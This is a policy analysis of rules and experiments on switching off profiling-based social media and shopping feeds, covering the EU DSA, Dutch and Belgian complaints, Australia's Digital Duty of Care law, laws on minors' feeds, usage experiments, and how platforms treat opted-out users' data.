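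Meta also argues that the European Commission and other European regulators should handle the issue, rather than national courts. Fabbri considers this legally unsound, since people can also enforce the DSA through private lawsuits. The Commission has not published an official interpretation of Article 27(3), so a Dutch court's ruling is the most detailed guide to what a compliant control looks like. The Commission's preliminary findings against Meta in July 2026 concerned how well the company had assessed the risks of addictive design, not Article 27(3).

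### YouTube's blank home page

EDRi filed its complaint about YouTube with the Belgian telecommunications regulator in March 2026. EDRi found that the only way to get recommendations that do not rely on profiling is to turn off YouTube History, which lets people find videos they have already watched. Reaching that setting takes five steps on the website and seven in the Android app. None of the screens mentions a non-profiled option, so users have to know in advance what turning off their history will do. One warns that the change "may limit or disable more personalized experiences across Google services".

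Users who complete these steps see a blank home page with a permanent prompt to turn their history back on, which takes two clicks.

YouTube still shows recommendations beside a video while it plays, and EDRi presumes that these do not rely on profiling. If so, YouTube could presumably recommend videos on the home page in the same way. EDRi suggests filling that page with the most-watched videos of the past hour, day or week. It also points to LinkedIn, which in February 2026 let users choose between "Most relevant first" and "Most recent first" at the top of the feed, and remembered their choice.

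The legal argument depends on the word "each" in Article 38. If the home page has its own recommender system, it needs its own option that doesn't use profiling. That option must still recommend something, so a blank page doesn't meet the requirement. Google might answer that a blank page involves no profiling, and some people who want to watch less YouTube may even prefer one.

The blank page also makes people's choices harder to interpret. A user who tries it for a day and goes back to personalised recommendations may dislike having no recommendations, and might have been happy with a list of popular videos. If YouTube counted such users as people who prefer personalisation, it would overstate how many do.

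No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the complaint. The Belgian regulator cannot decide all of it alone, because the DSA gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise compliance with Article 38. EDRi therefore proposed that the regulator ask the Commission to examine the case.

### What Australia's new law settles

In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Albanese, and communications minister, Wells, announced in *My feed, My Way* that social media platforms would have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. Users could opt in to personalised recommendations, or opt out and see the friends and creators they follow. According to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), the feed a user chooses could be their starting point every time they sign in. That would rule out the kind of reset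 that Bits of Freedom challenged in court.

Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law on 25 November 2026. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reported that the law requires online services to take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment. Services must also assess their risks every year and provide "user empowerment tools", which are the legal basis for the choice of feed.

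The draft legislation is less specific than the promise of a prompt. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a draft released in September, defined a user empowerment tool as one that lets users manage how a service's design features work for them, for example by controlling the kind of content it recommends. It left the minister to specify which services must provide which tools, and its provisions on these tools mentioned neither a prompt nor a following-only feed. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), a law firm commentary, similarly describes providers implementing such tools "as directed by the Minister".

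Before introducing the bill in October, the government removed the minister's discretion to define new kinds of harm, after critics warned of political censorship, as The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister’s powers* (2026) reported. The separate power over user tools seems to have survived, because the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's November report on the bill, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), still has a section on it. GeekRadar likewise describes the vote as establishing the legal framework. The wording of the prompt, the platforms that must show it and how long an answer lasts therefore probably depend on rules that the minister has yet to make.

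The advantage of this arrangement is that a minister can change the rules without waiting for a new Act if platforms find a way to comply on paper while steering people back to the personalised feed. But a later minister could also weaken the rules. Wells has pointed out that the Senate can disallow them. The Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* still objected that the draft left too much power in the minister's hands.

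Under the September draft, the duty of care would start 12 months after the bill received royal assent, and the minister announced a 12-month transition for platforms when Parliament passed the final version. Users are therefore unlikely to have a legal right to the prompt before late 2027.

### Active choice or an opt-in default

The Australian Greens wanted a stronger rule, and in April 2026 they introduced their own bill, which would have made algorithmic feeds opt-in. *Greens to take on big tech as Government’s social media ban fails* (Australian Greens, 2026) credited the advocacy group Teach Us Consent with laying the groundwork.

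The Australian government preferred that technology companies ask users whether they want the algorithm. Nukta's *Australia introduces digital duty of care bill* reported Wells's argument that many Australians enjoy the algorithm or find it useful and will want to choose it, but that companies should offer the choice and respect the answer. The government also avoided the labels "opt-in" and "opt-out", saying that the tools would provide both options, according to Information Age's *Digital duty of care to let Aussies opt out of social media*.

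The dispute over the default is mostly about people who don't answer the prompt, since the default would hardly matter if everyone answered thoughtfully. In a hypothetical example, 45 of every 100 users choose the personalised feed, 30 choose the following-only feed, and 25 close the notification without choosing. If those 25 stay on the personalised feed, 70% of users end up on it, compared with 45% if the platform switches them to the following-only feed. The prompt is the same in both cases, but the first is close to the opt-out system Australia already has, and the second is close to what the Greens wanted.

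The government's announcement did not settle what happens to these users. Rintoul reported in *Social media laws* that platforms would have to show a pop-up box. If people could not close the box without answering, everyone would answer, though not always after careful thought.

Advocates of an opt-in default can also point out that defaults have measured effects and that platforms earn more when people stay longer. A company that wants users on the personalised feed has a reason to make the prompt easy to ignore or to word it in its own favour. Under an opt-in default, it would have to persuade people to turn personalisation on, and would gain nothing if they ignored the prompt.

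The main argument for active choice is that nobody knows which feed undecided users would prefer. An opt-in default would take the personalised feed away from some people who like it and might never find the setting to restore it. Platforms might also respond by repeatedly asking users to opt in. The same could happen under the government's plan, because Wells said users would "have the ability to make that choice over and over". This could mean a setting that is always available, which would help users, or a recurring pop-up, which would resemble what the Amsterdam court objected to.

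*Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (The Queenslander, 2026) reported that the Greens eventually gave the government the votes it needed in the Senate, but they do not seem to have won the opt-in default. The deal gave social media users a right to sue platforms directly. The maximum fine also rose from A$109.2 million in the draft to A$109 million or 5% of global revenue, which could come to billions for the largest companies.

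### Whether an off switch is the right remedy

Some critics doubt that giving users a choice of feed deals with the main problem, whatever the default. Wells herself told the National Press Club that the law should move the burden from victims to the companies that create harmful environments. An off switch arguably puts the burden back on users, since each of them has to recognise the problem and act on it.

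Turning off recommendations also leaves other features in place. The September draft listed several as having "negative behavioural impacts", including endless feeds, view and engagement counts on posts, and posts that disappear after a limited time. A following-only feed can have all of these. Sarah Hanson-Young, the Greens' communications spokesperson, wanted companies to remove the "endless doomscroll" itself. In Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*, the clinical psychologist Danielle Einstein welcomed the government's recognition that algorithms alone do not cause online harm.

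Other harms affect people who have already opted out. If personalised feeds spread a false rumour before an election, the result still affects voters with chronological feeds. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) criticised the draft as narrow and described the duty as very unlikely to extend to risks to democracy, elections and media freedom, which are central to the EU's law.

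These objections are weaker because the switch is only part of the law. Australian platforms will also have to assess and reduce risks to their users, as the DSA requires of the largest platforms in Europe. A switch lets two people with different tastes use the same service differently, which general safety duties cannot do well. It seems a reasonable remedy for someone who just wants to see friends' posts, but a poor one for harm to society.

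### Turning personalisation off for minors

Lawmakers have been more willing to change the default for children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, bars platforms from giving under-18s an "addictive feed" unless a parent opts in. The term covers feeds that select or rank posts using information about the user or their device. Posts from accounts the child follows are still allowed. The Act was to take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalised the rules, and she published a proposed version in September 2025.

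California passed a similar law, SB 976, in 2024, and in September 2026 it added a ban on personalised feeds for under-16s. The ban goes further than changing a default, because they cannot turn a personalised feed on.

In the United States, such laws risk being struck down under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged SB 976, arguing that choosing what to show people is a form of expression. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to block the provisions on feeds but blocked one that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. The court reasoned that whether a feed is expressive depends on how each platform's algorithm works, so NetChoice could not settle the question for all its members at once. Individual companies could still bring their own cases.

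In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated some content moderation as a platform's own speech, but did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to what users do. A platform makes an editorial decision when it removes hate speech under its own rules, but it is less clear that it expresses anything when its model shows more diet videos to a teenager who lingers on them. Challenges to the 2026 ban are likely to depend on the same question.

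The Australian draft would have stopped social media services from using a "recommender feature" with under-16s. It defined this as selecting material by reference to any information associated with a user's account. Read literally, the definition would cover a following-only feed, because the list of accounts a person follows is associated with their account. This may matter little in practice, because Australia already bars under-16s from having social media accounts.

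The EU has taken a softer approach. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how platforms should protect minors under Article 28 of the DSA. They still allow personalised feeds for children, but recommend giving more weight to explicit signals, such as what a child says they want to see, than to engagement signals, such as what they linger over. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them when it judges whether a platform has met its duty to protect minors.

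All age-based rules are difficult to apply because a platform has to work out who is a child. It may inspect documents, analyse faces or infer age from behaviour, all of which involve more personal data. For this reason, the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee examined the implications of age checks for privacy and data security. A law that reduces profiling of children could therefore lead platforms to collect more data about everyone.

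### Which parts of personalisation the rules reach

Nearly all these rules govern how a platform serves a feed. They have much less effect on whether it records behaviour, builds a profile or trains its ranking model on the results.

| Rule | Collection | Building a profile | Training | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 38 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Dutch orders against Meta | No | No | No | Yes |
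| China's 2022 rules | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| "My Feed, My Way", as announced | No | No | No | Yes |
| New York's and California's bans for minors | No | No | No | Yes |
| EU guidelines on minors (not binding) | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |

A platform can comply with Article 38 by not using a user's profile to assemble the feed, even if it keeps the profile and continues to update it. The Dutch orders build on the same article and have the same limit. They make the choice easier to find and longer lasting, but data protection law governs what the platform may do with the user's clicks in the meantime.

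YouTube users have to turn off their watch history to change what the site recommends. EDRi wants Google to separate the two settings, so that people can keep their history without YouTube using it for recommendations. This would be more convenient for many users, but YouTube would then continue to collect their viewing data after they had turned off personalised recommendations. Even the present setting may achieve less than it appears to, because a company may still log views for other purposes when users pause or hide the history they can see.

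China's rules go a little further, requiring providers to offer not only the off switch but also a way for users to select or delete the tags about their personal characteristics that the system uses for recommendations. A user could remove a tag for gambling and keep one for football. This is useful only if the feed depends on those tags. A model that represents each person as a long list of numbers may have no single entry for gambling to delete.

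Australia's plan concerns which posts people see when they open the app. The minister could perhaps write a broader rule, but the draft's definitions did not obviously cover training. It defined the tools as controls over design features, and a recommender feature by how a service selects and displays material.

The EU's guidelines on minors are the main exception, since they also advise platforms not to rely on continuously recording most of what a child does on the service. New York regulates children's feeds in one law and limits how platforms keep and use minors' data in another, the Child Data Protection Act.

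## What each level of personalisation shows the user

The effect of turning personalisation off depends partly on what the platform shows once it stops using a profile to choose the feed. It might show friends' latest posts or the most-watched videos in the country, and a user may like one of these but not the other.

The table below sorts feeds into five personalisation tiers. The first three can work without an inferred profile.

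| Tier | Data about the user that may affect the feed | Order | Example | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Following-only | Accounts the user follows | Newest first | LinkedIn's "Most recent first" | Frequent posters crowd out everyone else |
| 2. Popular items | Region and language | Most watched, liked or bought | TikTok's "For You" tab with personalisation off | Almost everyone sees the same few things |
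| 3. Declared interests or current session | Chosen topics, or the item now open | Closeness to the topic or item | A list of videos from the same category as the one playing | Topics are too broad, or the feed gets stuck on one |
| 4. Behaviour on the service | Clicks, likes, follows and watch time | Predicted engagement | Facebook's recommended posts | One curious click brings more of the same |
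| 5. Behaviour across services | The same, plus activity elsewhere | Predicted engagement | Facebook in the United States, which also draws on AI chats | An interest from one part of life turns up in another |

### Feeds that need no profile

In a following-only feed, users can easily see why each post appears. But posts are ordered only by publication time, so an account that posts 20 times a day takes up 140 places a week, while a friend who posts every Sunday takes up one. A new user who follows nobody sees an empty page.

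The Finnish innovation fund Sitra (2024) reviewed how eight platforms let people turn off recommendations. It gave LinkedIn full marks for usability because users could switch to their contacts' latest posts temporarily or permanently. On TikTok, turning off personalisation changed both main tabs. "Following" switched from an algorithmic order to newest first, and "For You" switched to the most popular content, which Sitra called "pretty useless".

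Ranking by popularity gives new users something to look at, because the system needs to know little more than their location. But it ignores their interests, so a chess player and a gardener in the same city see the same football goals.

A non-personalised feed can still be hard to stop watching. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes a research app whose home page shows non-personalised videos from YouTube's own categories. One version of the app has endless scrolling and automatically plays a related video when one finishes. The researchers expected this version to weaken users' sense of control over what they did, even though it had no data on their tastes.

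The third tier adapts to what the user is doing now or has asked for. *WatchLens* (2026) used a test platform with 1,000 popular short videos in five categories. One group saw suggestions from the same category as the video they were watching, and the other saw a mixture of all five. The mixed group returned to the home feed more often, but both groups left the platform at similar rates. Matching suggestions to the current video's category therefore changed how people moved through the service, without any record of their past behaviour.

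The line between this tier and profiling is not entirely clear. One open video reveals little about a person, but a system that predicts someone's interests from the last fifty videos of a session arguably profiles them, even if it deletes the prediction when they close the app. Declared interests seem less likely to involve profiling, because the system can match posts to a topic the user has named without inferring anything.

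### Feeds built on behaviour

Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a typical fourth-tier feed, whose predictions depend partly on who and what the user has recently followed, liked or engaged with.

Meta has since moved into the fifth tier. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its generative AI features to personalise both content and ads. For example, a user who chats with Meta AI about hiking might then see more hiking recommendations. The Independent reported that the change covers voice chats as well as text, that users cannot opt out, and that it did not apply in the UK, South Korea or the European Union at launch. Meta points to its feed controls and ad preferences, but these adjust what a user sees and do not stop Meta from using the chats.

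Avoiding the chatbot may not be enough either, because Facebook's revised privacy policy also covers what other people tell the AI about a user (Naidu, 2025, *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*).

The second step concerns behaviour outside Meta's services. Other businesses already sent data to Meta about what people did on their websites and apps, and Meta used it to choose ads. *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that from July Meta would also use this data for home feeds and AI responses in the United States and several other countries. Users can turn this personalisation off, but Meta will keep collecting the data. Europe is excluded "for now", according to Punto Informatico's *Meta usa i dati esterni per l'AI e il feed*.

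More data can make predictions better or worse. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a nephew's dinosaur party may not want a month of dinosaur recommendations. A user who turns off only the data from other businesses moves down towards the fourth tier, where the feed still depends on a profile.

### Alibaba's home page without personal data

The largest measured effects of removing personal data come from shopping. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) worked with Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, on an experiment to simulate a strict privacy law. For a random 555,800 customers, they stopped the home page's recommendation algorithm from using personal data, including demographics and each customer's history of browsing, clicking and buying. (A 2023 summary of the same title from USC Marshall, a business school, instead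 describes about half a million customers split evenly between this treatment and a control group.)

CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun teaches, published these figures:

| Measure | Result without personal data |
|---|---|
| Different products recommended | About 280,000, down from 4 million |
| Share of recommendation slots taken by the top 1,000 products | 90% |
| Click-through rate | Down 75.3% |
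| Page views | Down 33.6% |
| Value of sales | Down 81.1% |
| Number of transactions | Down 86% |

A little arithmetic shows why clicks fall and recommendations become concentrated at the same time. Let $p_{ui}$ be the chance that user $u$ clicks on product $i$, and suppose the page has room for one product. With personal data, the system can pick the best product for each user. Without it, the system has to pick the one product with the highest average chance across all users. The second method can never get more clicks than the first:

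$$\max_i \; \mathbb{E}_u[p_{ui}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_u\big[\max_i \; p_{ui}\big]$$

Suppose that customers fall into ten equal groups, each with a favourite kind of product. A customer has a 20% chance of clicking on the favourite and a 3% chance of clicking on anything else. A personalised page shows each customer their favourite and gets a click from 20% of visitors. A page that shows everyone the same product gets $0.1 \times 20\% + 0.9 \times 3\% = 4.7\%$, a fall of about three-quarters. If one group is slightly larger than the others, its favourite fills every slot on the unpersonalised page. The gap shrinks when people want similar things, so removing personalisation probably reduces clicks much more for a shop with millions of products than for a page of national news.

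Smaller sellers depend on the system to find the few people who want what they make. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 54% of their page views and 90% of their sales value, compared with 27% and 79% for leading sellers. USC Marshall describes large merchants as not significantly affected, which is hard to reconcile with a 79% loss, although they did lose less than smaller sellers. Browsing and purchases fell most among women, newer customers and people from smaller cities and towns.

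The experiment changed only the home page, and customers could still search for products, so it seems unlikely that they cut their total shopping by anything like 81%. The result is better evidence of how much the home page helped people find products than of how much they would buy under a real privacy law, which would restrict every shop and give each a reason to design a better page.

### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

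During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. The participants were already heavy users. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that those who kept the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time per day than the average monthly active user in the United States, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut daily time by about a fifth ($1.37 / 1.73 \approx 0.79$).

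The mix of content also changed. Each cell shows the average share of the feed, followed by the change under chronological order.

| Content | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5%, up by 15.2% | 5.3%, up by 4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6%, up by 68.8% | 1.3%, up by 22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2%, down by 43% | 1.6%, no decrease |

The percentage changes look dramatic partly because the shares were small. On Facebook, posts from untrustworthy sources would go from about 26 in every thousand to 44, and uncivil posts from 32 to 18. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the differences in untrustworthy and uncivil content were not statistically significant on Instagram.

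Sorting by time made the feed both politer and less reliable. A likely explanation is that it stopped the ranking from promoting posts that would get a reaction, which can favour arguments, and from demoting sources that Facebook distrusted.

The second job was unusually important during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed around the election, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible. The control group's feed therefore changed during the study. Using separate data from Meta, they estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views on the algorithmic feed fell by about 24% in this period.

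In the original results, the algorithmic feed had 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had lowered that number by 24% throughout the study, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78. By this rough correction, switching to chronological order would have increased untrustworthy content by around 29% rather than 69%. The true figure is uncertain because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and the changes did not cover the whole experiment. Still, the original figure probably overstates how much a chronological feed would increase untrustworthy content in an ordinary month.

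The chronological feed had no significant effect on political polarisation, knowledge or other key attitudes. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* similarly found that cutting feed content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% had no measurable effect on attitudes. But *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the chronological feed experiment could not detect whether ranking changes attitudes indirectly, by rewarding people for producing certain kinds of posts, because most users kept their ranked feeds.

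### Douyin without an account

The Meta experiment measured what happened while people had a different feed. An experiment on Douyin also followed its participants afterwards. Its team included Juanjuan Meng, one of the Peking University researchers who later designed the trials of prompts on Douyin.

*Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, by Gao, Gao and colleagues, describes a planned four-week experiment with three groups, starting on 9 December 2024. The control group would use Douyin as they liked, the "no personalisation" group would use it only while logged out, as guests, and the "no usage" group would stay off it. People in the last two groups would earn an extra 10 yuan (a little over a dollar) for each week they complied. A program would check eight times a day whether those two groups' accounts were online, and all participants would upload screenshots of their screen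 time. Monitoring would continue for four weeks after the compliance payments stopped.

The results come from the abstract of a talk, *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction*, which gives the direction of the effects but not their size. Compared with the control group, the group without personalisation used Douyin significantly less after the intervention. They also reported being more efficient at work or study and had a more negative attitude towards the app. The group that gave up Douyin did not significantly change how much they used it afterwards, and their mental health got worse. Neither group changed in cognitive ability or in how polarised their opinions were.

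Watching the unpersonalised feed seems to have led people to use the app less afterwards, perhaps because it gave them something to compare the personalised feed with, or because it weakened the habit of expecting something good on every visit. The drop doesn't seem to be explained by out-of-date profiles making the feed duller when people logged back in, because the people who stopped using Douyin had equally old profiles and their use did not fall.

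The finding on efficiency is weaker because participants rated themselves, on a scale from their worst ever to their best possible, and knew which group they were in. Logging out removes more than personalisation, since guests also lose the accounts they follow and many of the app's social features. The logged-out feed is therefore not quite the same as the one people get when they turn off personalisation in Douyin itself.

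### Replications from 2025 and 2026

Several later experiments have found that people use a service less without personalisation, though not always. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, run with an Indian platform similar to TikTok. Two million users got randomly chosen posts for a month, while six million kept the personalised feed. The users with random posts spent 35% less time on the platform but viewed only 14% fewer posts, which suggests that they spent less time on each one.

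Kalra was mainly interested in "toxic" posts, meaning political posts that attack or threaten India's Muslim minority. The average user saw 27% fewer of them, but some users saw more, because a random feed gives everyone roughly the same mixture. Users who had previously seen the most toxic posts saw 49% fewer than similar users in the control group, while those who had seen the fewest saw about 13 a month instead of 10. Users also partly made up for the change by becoming 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one.

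Two smaller studies looked at TikTok. In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 users spent a week with their normal feed and then a week with a less personalised one. In the second week, they opened TikTok less often, spent less time on it and reported more control over their use, but they also enjoyed it less. Everyone used the feeds in the same order, so some of the change could come from taking part in a study or from other differences between the two weeks.

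*What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) reports a two-week experiment with 612 people in the EU, where the Digital Services Act requires TikTok to let users turn personalisation off. Turning it off significantly reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health or political polarisation. The Douyin experiment also found no change in polarisation.

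X is the exception. Gauthier and colleagues paid users to stay on an assigned feed for about seven weeks. Moving from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one lowered a combined measure of engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, too little to rule out chance. Moving the other way raised it by 0.14. The measure came from surveys rather than logs, which may hide small changes. People who have built up a good list of accounts on X may also lose less when they see only those accounts.

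No one seems to have repeated the Alibaba experiment at another shop, so it is unclear whether its very large effects are typical. Better evidence than self-ratings may be coming for the effects on study and work. Gong et al. (2025), in *The impact of algorithm and digital addiction on human capital accumulation*, registered a trial with about 900 undergraduates in the four weeks before their final exams and planned to use university records of attendance and academic performance.

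### Lost value or unwanted use

A 35% fall in use could mean that people have lost something they valued, as a platform might argue, or that they have escaped something they never wanted so much of, as a critic might argue. Usage data cannot show which is true, because either would produce the same fall.

To see what is missing, suppose a user watches for an hour a day and drops to 40 minutes when personalisation goes off. The user gives up $L = 20$ minutes and keeps $R = 40$. Let $v$ be the value of each lost minute to the user on reflection, $c$ the value of a minute of whatever they do instead, and $d$ the drop in value of each remaining minute because the feed is now less interesting. The change in the user's welfare is

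$$\Delta W = L\,(c - v) - R\,d$$

| Invented user | $v$ | $c$ | $d$ | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses videos they valued | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 20 × (2 − 3) − 40 × 0.5 = −40 |
| Escapes unwanted scrolling | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 20 × (2 − 1) − 40 × 0.25 = +10 |

The platform's logs contain $L$ and $R$, which are the same for both users, but none of the other three numbers. Choosing to watch would normally suggest that $v$ is larger than $c$, but not if people often watch for longer than they think they should. The second user also gains overall despite having a worse feed, so the TikTok finding that people had more control and less enjoyment is not a contradiction.

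The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026) describes a field experiment with 1,933 people in which one group could set their own daily limits for each app and usually could not override them straight away. Limits were optional, and people who were happy with their habits had no reason to set them, but this group still used their phones less than the control group. This suggests that some screen time is unwanted and supports the critic's reading of that portion, though it does not show that personalisation was responsible.

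The Douyin result supports the same reading more directly. Once people were no longer paid to stay logged out, they only partly returned to their old habits. If they had simply missed the personalised feed, one would expect a full return. But the Alibaba result is easier to read as a loss for customers. People rarely shop compulsively for something like a fishing rod, and a page that shows everyone the same 1,000 products makes it harder to find one. Some of the lost purchases may still have been impulse buys that customers would have regretted.

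What people do instead also matters. Iyer reports that participants with chronological feeds in the Meta experiment spent 36% more time on TikTok (roughly two extra hours over the whole study) and 20% more on YouTube (roughly six). Kalra's most affected users also said they spent more time on other platforms. A person who leaves one personalised feed for another has not gained much freedom, and $c$ may be no higher than $v$.

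Becker Friedman Institute's *Time Based Competition Defines Digital Markets* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers paid thousands of Facebook and Instagram users $4 for each hour they cut, and tracked all their phone activity to see where the time went. A similar study of people who turn off personalisation could distinguish those who move to another app from those who put the phone down. Researchers would still need to ask people how they felt about the time they had given up.

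### What people learn from a poor alternative

Each of these experiments compares personalisation with a single replacement. Kalra's used random posts, which almost nobody would choose for a real product, and Alibaba's used something close to a list of bestsellers. The measured loss is the gap between the personalised feed and that replacement, so a better replacement would make it smaller.

The same is true when users choose for themselves. Sitra rated Snapchat's non-personalised version 1 out of 5 because it mixed friends' posts with unfiltered material from strangers and was "effectively unusable". As with YouTube's blank home page, people who try it and switch back may be rejecting only the alternative they were offered. Pinterest did not seem to let users turn personalisation off in 2024.

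When users can choose only between a personalised feed and a bad alternative, the share who leave is the minimum who would leave for a better one. If 10% leave for the bad alternative, at least 10% would leave for one that everybody likes at least as much. Their choice doesn't show whether the other 90% love personalisation or would switch if they had a decent alternative. When a company reports low uptake of a poor alternative, the figure therefore reflects the quality of that alternative as much as the appeal of the company's algorithm.

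A good non-profiled feed could combine the first three tiers. It might start with recent posts from followed accounts and limit how many one account can have in a row, so that users still see friends who post only once a week. It could then show popular posts on topics the user has chosen, with some from other topics in case the user's list is too narrow. A shop could similarly combine recommendations based on the season, the category a customer has opened and the product on the screen.

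A non-personalised feed should also keep the protections that do not depend on knowing the user. A platform can demote spam or an unreliable news source for everyone, and the Facebook results suggest that people see more bad information when a chronological feed removes this demotion. Endless scrolling and autoplay are separate decisions from personalisation, as SwitchTube's app shows, so users could have separate switches for them. This feed would probably still be less absorbing than a personalised one, but fewer people would reject it for working badly.

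Most of the experiments so far lasted between a week and three months, which may be too short for people to follow new accounts, choose topics and get used to a different feed. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that platforms exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months to measure long-term effects, and publish the combined results. A platform could similarly give a random group of users a well-made non-profiled feed for a year, then ask which feed they wanted to keep now that they knew both.

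## What the ranking model learns from when some users opt out

Turning personalisation off may change only the feed, while the platform continues to collect users' data, profile them and train its models. YouTube, TikTok and Meta each publish some information about what they do with the data of people who opt out, but not enough for those users to be sure how their data is used.

### What companies do with the data after an opt-out

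YouTube is the most specific of the three. Its *Manage your recommendations and search results* suggests turning off watch history when people don't want what they watch to influence later recommendations, such as when researching a school project on a subject that doesn't otherwise interest them. But videos they have liked still affect recommendations, and other activity in their Google account may too.

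It is less clear whether YouTube stops recording the views. YouTube promises in *View, delete, or turn on or off watch history* that videos watched with history off "won't show up in your history", a list the user can see. It does not say there whether it keeps a separate log or trains the shared model on those views. It presumably has to count them somewhere, since it displays a total under each video.

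TikTok's privacy policy varies by region. In the version for "other regions", archived in TermsHub's *查看政策在不同版本之间的内容变化* (2026), the company says it records how people interact with content, which videos they watch and what they search for. Nothing in its list of the data it collects depends on whether personalisation is on. TikTok says it also infers people's interests, gender and age range "for the purpose of personalising content", which could mean that the inferences stop when personalisation is off, though the passage doesn't state this. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes a clause from a TikTok privacy policy that lets the company use data to train its "machine learning models and algorithms". The clause, as quoted, makes no exception for people who have opted out.

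TikTok has also widened the data it may collect in Europe. Duong (2025) reports in *TikTok expands data collection in Europe, the United Kingdom and Switzerland* that from 30 November 2025 the company's policy covered what people do on websites they open inside the app and their precise location, where previously it had covered only approximate location.

Meta's published descriptions mostly cover ranking. Meta (2024) listed how it selects and ranks content among its "consumer profiling techniques". 9to5Mac quoted Meta's promise to offer European users unranked Stories and Reels, but the promise does not cover what Meta records while people view them.

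The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has gone further than Article 38 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) by reading the Act together with data protection law. According to its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September, a platform should not continue to collect and process personal data to profile a user while the non-profiled option is on. In a factsheet on the earlier draft, the EDPB (2025) had explained that this includes profiling "for future recommendations".

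Meta had asked the board to remove this rule. It argued that neither law contains such a restriction, that stopping collection would be technically difficult when people switch feeds several times in one session, and that their personalised feed would be worse each time they switched back. Meta would have had little reason to make these arguments unless it was collecting such data or wanted to be able to.

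Meta's point about a worse feed seems weak for people who switch only briefly. If someone uses an app for an hour a day for four years and then spends a week on the chronological feed, the gap in their record is about 0.5%. A year away would matter more, because ranking models rely heavily on recent behaviour, but a person who stays away that long has shown little interest in keeping their profile up to date.

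The board's rule leaves some room for argument. It applies to data that a platform collects to profile the user, so a company might claim that it can still train the shared model on an opted-out user's clicks as long as it builds no profile of that person.

| With personalisation off | Does the company still collect behaviour? | Does it still build a profile? | Does it still train on the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
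| YouTube (watch history off) | It doesn't say whether it logs views elsewhere | Not from new views for recommendations, but likes and other Google activity may count | It doesn't say |
| TikTok | Probably, since its list of collected data doesn't depend on the setting | It doesn't say | Perhaps, under a general clause on training |
| Meta | Probably, judging by its objection to the EDPB's rule | Probably, for the same reason | Unclear |

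When Australia announced its plan for a choice of feed, Dali Kaafar, director of the Cyber Security Hub at Macquarie University, told the university that Australians would be able to opt out of the feed but not of being profiled. He called an opt-out "the weakest version of a good idea" because a person opts out once, while the platform keeps learning from every tap and pause.

Kaafar is probably right about Meta and may be right about TikTok. YouTube is a partial exception because it has promised not to base recommendations on new views. But his remedies would not solve the problem he describes. He wants platforms to make the safer setting the default and to face limits on what their algorithms can optimise for, which is now mainly people's attention. A platform could meet both demands and still profile every user. To stop the profiling, Australia would need a rule closer to the EDPB's,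 and the government's announcement included nothing like it.

### Whether anyone can check

The EU's largest platforms have to pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the public versions of the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings had an effect, but did not report its size. The auditors for Facebook and Instagram confirmed that users could find and change the option. TikTok's auditors said they could not obtain enough evidence to tell whether the options had worked properly throughout the audit period.

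TikTok therefore got a worse result than the others, although its auditors may only have been more candid about a difficulty they all faced. Solarova and colleagues point out that an auditor using these methods can verify that a non-profiled mode exists, but not that it eliminates profiling. They also cite evidence that platforms' own explanations can be wrong. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

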